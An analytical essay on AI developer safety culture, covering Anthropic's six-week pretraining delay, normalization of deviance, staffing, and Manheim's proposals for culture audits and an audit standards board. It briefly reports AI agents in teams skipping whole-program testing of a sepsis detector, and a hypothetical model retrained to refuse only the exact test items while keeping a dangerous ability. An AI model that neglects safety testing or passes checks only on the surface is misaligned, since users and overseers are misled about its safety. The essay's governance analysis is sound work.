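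On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

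Critics had already questioned Anthropic's sincerity. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the company's proposal for a global slowdown was not genuine and that Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The delay is some evidence against that, because it set Anthropic back. It addresses less of the concern raised by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who told Fortune (2026) after the summer's slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions.

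Together, the two decisions suggest that Anthropic will give up some speed for safety but no longer wants to promise to do so. That makes Manheim's description of companies that simply put profit first look too strong. But nothing obliges Anthropic to delay again, and a future chief executive under more financial pressure might not. OpenAI's policy had committed it to pause development if a model reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, and in August it slowed work on Astra for that reason. A company can evidently keep a written commitment despite competition, at least when the pause is short.

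### How safe practice wears away

Commercial pressure can also weaken safety without anyone deciding to accept more risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* identifies four mechanisms behind the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that all four now operate at AI developers:

- **Production pressure** shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. AI developers face pressure from one another and from the rivalry between the United States and China.
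- **False assurance from past success** means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Earlier shuttle flights had come back with eroded seals, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Similarly, every model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next.
- **Structural secrecy** arises when the ordinary division of labour keeps information from those who could act on it. Nobody has to hide anything. What happened at OpenAI between late May and early July fits this description well.
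- **Weakened oversight** occurs when the overseer comes to rely on the company it oversees, as the FAA did with Boeing. AI developers largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

Manheim argues from three disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so his argument cannot show how many organisations with the same problems never had a disaster. He admits that "consistency is not proof", and that AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were.

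It does suggest a way to tell drift from learning. If a developer is learning, its safety policy should change after new information about safety, whereas under normalization of deviance it should change after competitive events and become more permissive. Anthropic's reasons for its February change included both the ambiguous test results and competitors' behaviour, so that change fits either account. The November delay looks more like learning, but two decisions are far too few to establish a pattern.

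A simpler explanation, from the LessWrong post on carefully bootstrapped alignment, is that safety rules decay because staff stop believing in them. Engineers who have sat through pointless tests come to see safety procedures as being just for show, and those who doubt the risk look for ways around them. In the comments, someone described a laboratory that handled dangerous viruses, where workers wore pressurised suits and had trained for about a month. They still put off replacing filters and batteries when their suits alerted them, apparently because nothing bad had happened the last time. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that even personal danger, which Manheim expects to keep people careful, can lose its effect. If the post is right, an AI developer could also make matters worse by copying aviation rules that its engineers can see do not fit their work.

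### Who the companies hire

The last obstacle Manheim describes is that AI companies do not hire people who care about safety culture. Even if managers want a safety culture, an indifferent workforce will not produce one. Airlines have an advantage because the pilots they recruit have already learned to use checklists and report errors.

The evidence since 2023 is mixed. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter shows that many employees worry about where AI is heading, and OpenAI and Anthropic have moved staff into safety work. But a researcher can fear superintelligence and still not care enough about safety culture to report an odd test result. Some of the people most committed to safety have also left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar,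 who had stayed less than a year.

Since 2023 AI agents have also taken over much of the developers' own work, and agents in teams can neglect safety much as people do. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. With the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or fix the harms they found. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's work, usually helped, most reliably alongside a written safety specification. The study covered only Claude models, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap between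 teams and single agents in a second task, recommending news articles.

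## How would such a culture be built, and how has the proposal been received?

In his 2023 summary, *Safety culture for AI is important*, Manheim names three practices that could help AI developers build a safety culture: analysing future risks, red-teaming (deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its failures before others do) and audits. He also wants real commitment from industry leaders. He describes each only briefly, and most of the detail comes from a 2025 paper on audits that he wrote with four co-authors.

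The practices are meant to work even though AI risks do not fit routines such as checklists. Yet Manheim also hopes that new tools can "routinize and inculcate" a safety culture. These aims are compatible if the activity is routine but its content changes. For example, a red team can repeat the exercise with every new model and try different attacks each time.

New risks are hard to anticipate. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model together to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that a model that only produced text could not do this. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that no internal audit had tested for the risk because it was still speculative. A premortem might have helped. In this exercise, a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists possible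 reasons, which lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

### The circle, and a partial way out

Audits work best where people already care about safety, but Manheim also wants audits to help create that concern. Manheim and colleagues write that a company that regards an audit as hostile or pointless ignores the problems the auditors find, patches them as cheaply as it can, or deceives the auditors.

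Manheim's partial answer in 2023 was that an audit can at least make a lack of safety common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows. Suppose a developer's engineers, customers and insurers each privately suspect that it ignores warnings. An insurer that raises its price may lose the business to a rival, and an engineer who complains alone may look like a crank. A published audit gives them all the same facts at once, so each can expect the others to act. Higher insurance costs can then put pressure even on managers who don't care about safety. INPO's grades put pressure on nuclear companies in a similar way, although the public never sees them.

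But the auditors first have to find out the truth, and an indifferent company has reasons to hide it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. So for now, an audit is more likely to expose a careless developer than a dishonest one.

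### What an audit of culture would inspect

Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as well as its models. One reason is technical: if someone has tampered with the training data, the finished model may show no sign of it. Another is that the company's habits affect what happens to the next model. To judge a developer's safety culture, auditors would look at:

- **Risk registers**, which list the dangers the company has identified and what it is doing about each one.
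- **Internal reporting**, including protection for staff who report safety failures and incentives to do so.
- **Procedures for stopping** development or training when somebody raises a concern.
- **Staff surveys** about the risks and how the company looks for new ones, much as the FAA surveys its own staff.

Auditors would also want records of how staff had used these systems and of exercises that tested them. If a company has had several serious incidents and nobody has ever used its procedure for stopping training, auditors can learn more from that than from the procedure itself. But companies can still produce records for show. Surveys come closer to measuring what Schein called underlying assumptions, but staff may give the answers they think their managers want.

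Auditing of this kind requires a lot of access. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to work inside a company under a confidentiality agreement, but they insist that the agreement be public. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the auditors found no problems or were forbidden to report them.

### Why auditors should report problems that the company has fixed

Developers often use tests to find faults, fix them and test again. This is sensible engineering, but Manheim and colleagues argue that it is a bad way to run an audit if the final report leaves out the faults. They compare it to a company that lies to its financial auditors, which does not become trustworthy by correcting the figures they caught, because others may also be false. Similarly, a developer that submits an unsafe model and expects the auditors to find the problems has already failed to build a safe one.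 Unreported fixes also prevent other developers from learning what went wrong and what worked.

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have a model that fails a safety test. The test has 200 requests for help attacking a water company's control systems, and a model passes if it helps with no more than two. Each model helps with 30. Both companies retrain their models to refuse, after which each model helps with only one and passes.

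| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| **Product-only audit** | Passed: helped with 1 of 200 | Passed: helped with 1 of 200 |
| **Culture audit** | | |
| First result | Helped with 30 of 200 | Helped with 30 of 200 |
| Who found the problem | Alder's own red team, before the audit | The auditors |
| Risk register | An entry with a named person responsible | No entry |
| What staff did | An engineer halted the release, and managers backed the decision | Two engineers had noticed the problem but told nobody |
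| How the company checked the fix | With 200 new requests | With the original 200 requests |

The companies look identical in the product-only audit, but the culture audit gives a reader good reason to worry about Birch, whose model may have learned to refuse only those 200 requests. Manheim and colleagues note that a model retrained this way often keeps the dangerous ability, which a user can bring out with clever wording or further training. An outsider who knew about the first failure would know to check whether Birch's model still has that ability.

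Alder's report contains an embarrassing failure that its own staff found, and a hasty customer might hold that against the company. Manheim and colleagues think auditors should expect a responsible developer to have records of such failures, and should treat their absence as a warning sign. At nuclear plants, too, a long list of minor problems can be a healthy sign. But if customers punish developers for recording failures, developers will record fewer of them.

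### Why a standing board?

Auditors need standards so that they look for the same things at every company. Manheim and colleagues propose an audit standards board, a standing independent body that would set and keep revising these standards. They model it partly on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules and issues guidance when new questions arise.

They prefer a board to fixed rules mainly because AI develops so quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images. An audit standard written for the original version would have been badly out of date. Fixed limits can also become targets. If a rule allows a risk score of up to 10 and safety work is expensive, companies have a reason to aim for 9.9. Once a test is public, its contents can also end up in a model's training data, so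 a good score means little.

The board would therefore rely mainly on principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, supplemented by more detailed rules that it could change. Developers would take part, along with auditors, regulators and people whom AI systems may harm. Manheim and colleagues expect that taking part would make developers more willing to accept the standards, and that this would help build a safety culture. But taking part would also give developers a chance to weaken the standards. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that a board would not by itself prevent an industry from capturing its overseers. They leave the board's funding, structure and powers to a future coalition, though these would largely determine whether the board could resist pressure from developers.

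There is also a tension in the board's proposed role. Manheim and colleagues write that audits should provide transparency, not create requirements. A financial auditor who finds that a company is insolvent has done a good audit, and others decide what happens next. Manheim and colleagues apply the same principle to the people who design audits, leaving regulators and lawmakers to decide whether developers must do red-teaming. But their later recommendations would have the board create requirements, because they say standards groups should define tests that models must pass, and that development or release should halt if a model fails.

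The two passages are partly compatible. The board could write the test, the auditors could report the result and a government could make the pass mark binding. International standards often work like this. They have no legal force of their own, but companies write them into contracts and regulators adopt them. However, Manheim and colleagues warn that limits like a compulsory pass mark will become targets. It would be more consistent for the board to decide how auditors run and report a test, and for regulators to decide which results block a release. The drawback is that regulators are slow, which was a large part of the case for a board.

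### Can a company install a culture?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll and three colleagues warn that nobody can install a culture like an operating system. They don't cite Manheim, but their warning applies directly to his remedies because it also covers the practices that are supposed to produce a culture.

A company could appoint an official critic, but in experiments on teams, a participant told to play devil's advocate has had limited effect when the others could see that the dissent was a procedural exercise. Kroll and his colleagues argue that a real critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Without these, the company appears to scrutinise its decisions but its risks stay the same. Engineers objected to Challenger's launch but could not stop it, so an organisation has to do more than permit objections. It has to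 agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again under pressure to launch.

Kroll and his colleagues take their example of how to do this from the software industry. Google and other large technology companies practise site reliability engineering, which sets a limit on how unreliable an online service may become. Once a service exceeds the limit, delaying new features becomes acceptable despite the cost. Executives can often overrule the delay, but the practice deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards. It works partly because a company loses money when its service fails. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and his colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

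Manheim's 2023 summary is somewhat open to this criticism, because it describes the next step as building a "repertoire of tools" to instil a culture, which sounds like installing one. But it also says that people build culture and that leaders must genuinely commit to it. The 2025 paper comes closer to addressing authority. It notes that crewed spaceflight gave lower-level decision-makers more veto power, and suggests that AI developers could adopt similar norms. It doesn't explain who at a developer would hold such a veto, or what would protect an engineer who used it to delay an expensive launch. Auditors could ask who has recently tried to stop a project, whether managers overruled them and whether they still work there.

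Kroll and his colleagues also point out that little research has examined whether documentation makes systems safer, and they want studies of whether auditing reduces risk. Manheim and his colleagues argue mostly by analogy with other industries and report no trial of a culture audit at an AI developer.

Both groups think AI needs a safety culture, but they also disagree about which dangers matter. Kroll and his colleagues reject the focus on hypothetical future AI because they think it distracts people from present harms, whereas Manheim's first remedy is to look for future risks.

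### Who has taken up the proposal?

The proposal drew little direct response. On LessWrong, *Safety culture for AI is important* received one long comment, from the reader who objected that the worst reactor accidents came after Three Mile Island, and Manheim replied briefly. The reader also planned to share the manuscript at work while pushing for adversarial testing of chatbots there.

Kolt and colleagues make the clearest outside use of the preprint in their proposal for sharing safety information. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two of the co-authors were based there, so the preprint reached at least a few people at an AI developer. They drew more on Manheim's point about reporting than on his remedies. Their own proposal, however, might attract even a company with little concern for safety, because only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from the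 others, and the company might join to learn what its competitors know.

The 2025 audit paper in *AI & Society* cites the preprint twice, but these are self-citations by Manheim. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including an earlier version of the audit paper. Hatz groups it with work that calls for a single external oversight body, and does not cite the preprint.

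Like Manheim and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, with periodic assessments of slow-moving matters such as safety culture and automated monitoring of things that change quickly. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. This is more specific than the board that Manheim and colleagues describe. Both proposals borrow from financial auditing, so their resemblance is not evidence that one influenced the other.

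Companies may sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The code suggests several signs of such a culture, including leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. These resemble what Manheim and colleagues would have auditors look for, but the code's drafters could have taken them from banking or aviation.

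Manheim's influence is easier to trace in technical standards, which ALTER helps draft. The international standard on human oversight is close to final. ALTER has also contributed to a document on the risks of generative AI, where it wanted loss of control and bioterrorism listed, and to another on reliability. These standards are not binding, but ALTER expects courts and governments to consult them when they ask whether a company followed accepted practice. Manheim has spent much of his time on a separate project that surveyed experts to find where they agree about testing AI. Most of this work concerns how to test and oversee AI systems, so it would affect a developer's culture only indirectly.

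Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, recently proposed a new institution for AI, and Sam Altman promoted the idea. ALTER reports that language models estimated a 40% probability that its 2025 paper "substantively informed" the proposal, directly or indirectly.

This is weak evidence. Unless a model had access to records of how Hassabis developed the proposal, its estimate could rest only on general knowledge and the similarity of the texts, and other people had published similar ideas. ALTER does not name the models or give the question it asked them, and a question that mentions one paper may make that paper seem more important than it was. "Directly or indirectly" could also cover almost any route by which an idea spreads. Even at face value, an estimate of 40% means the paper more likely than not had no substantive influence. A citation in the proposal, or a statement from someone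 who helped write it, would be much stronger evidence.
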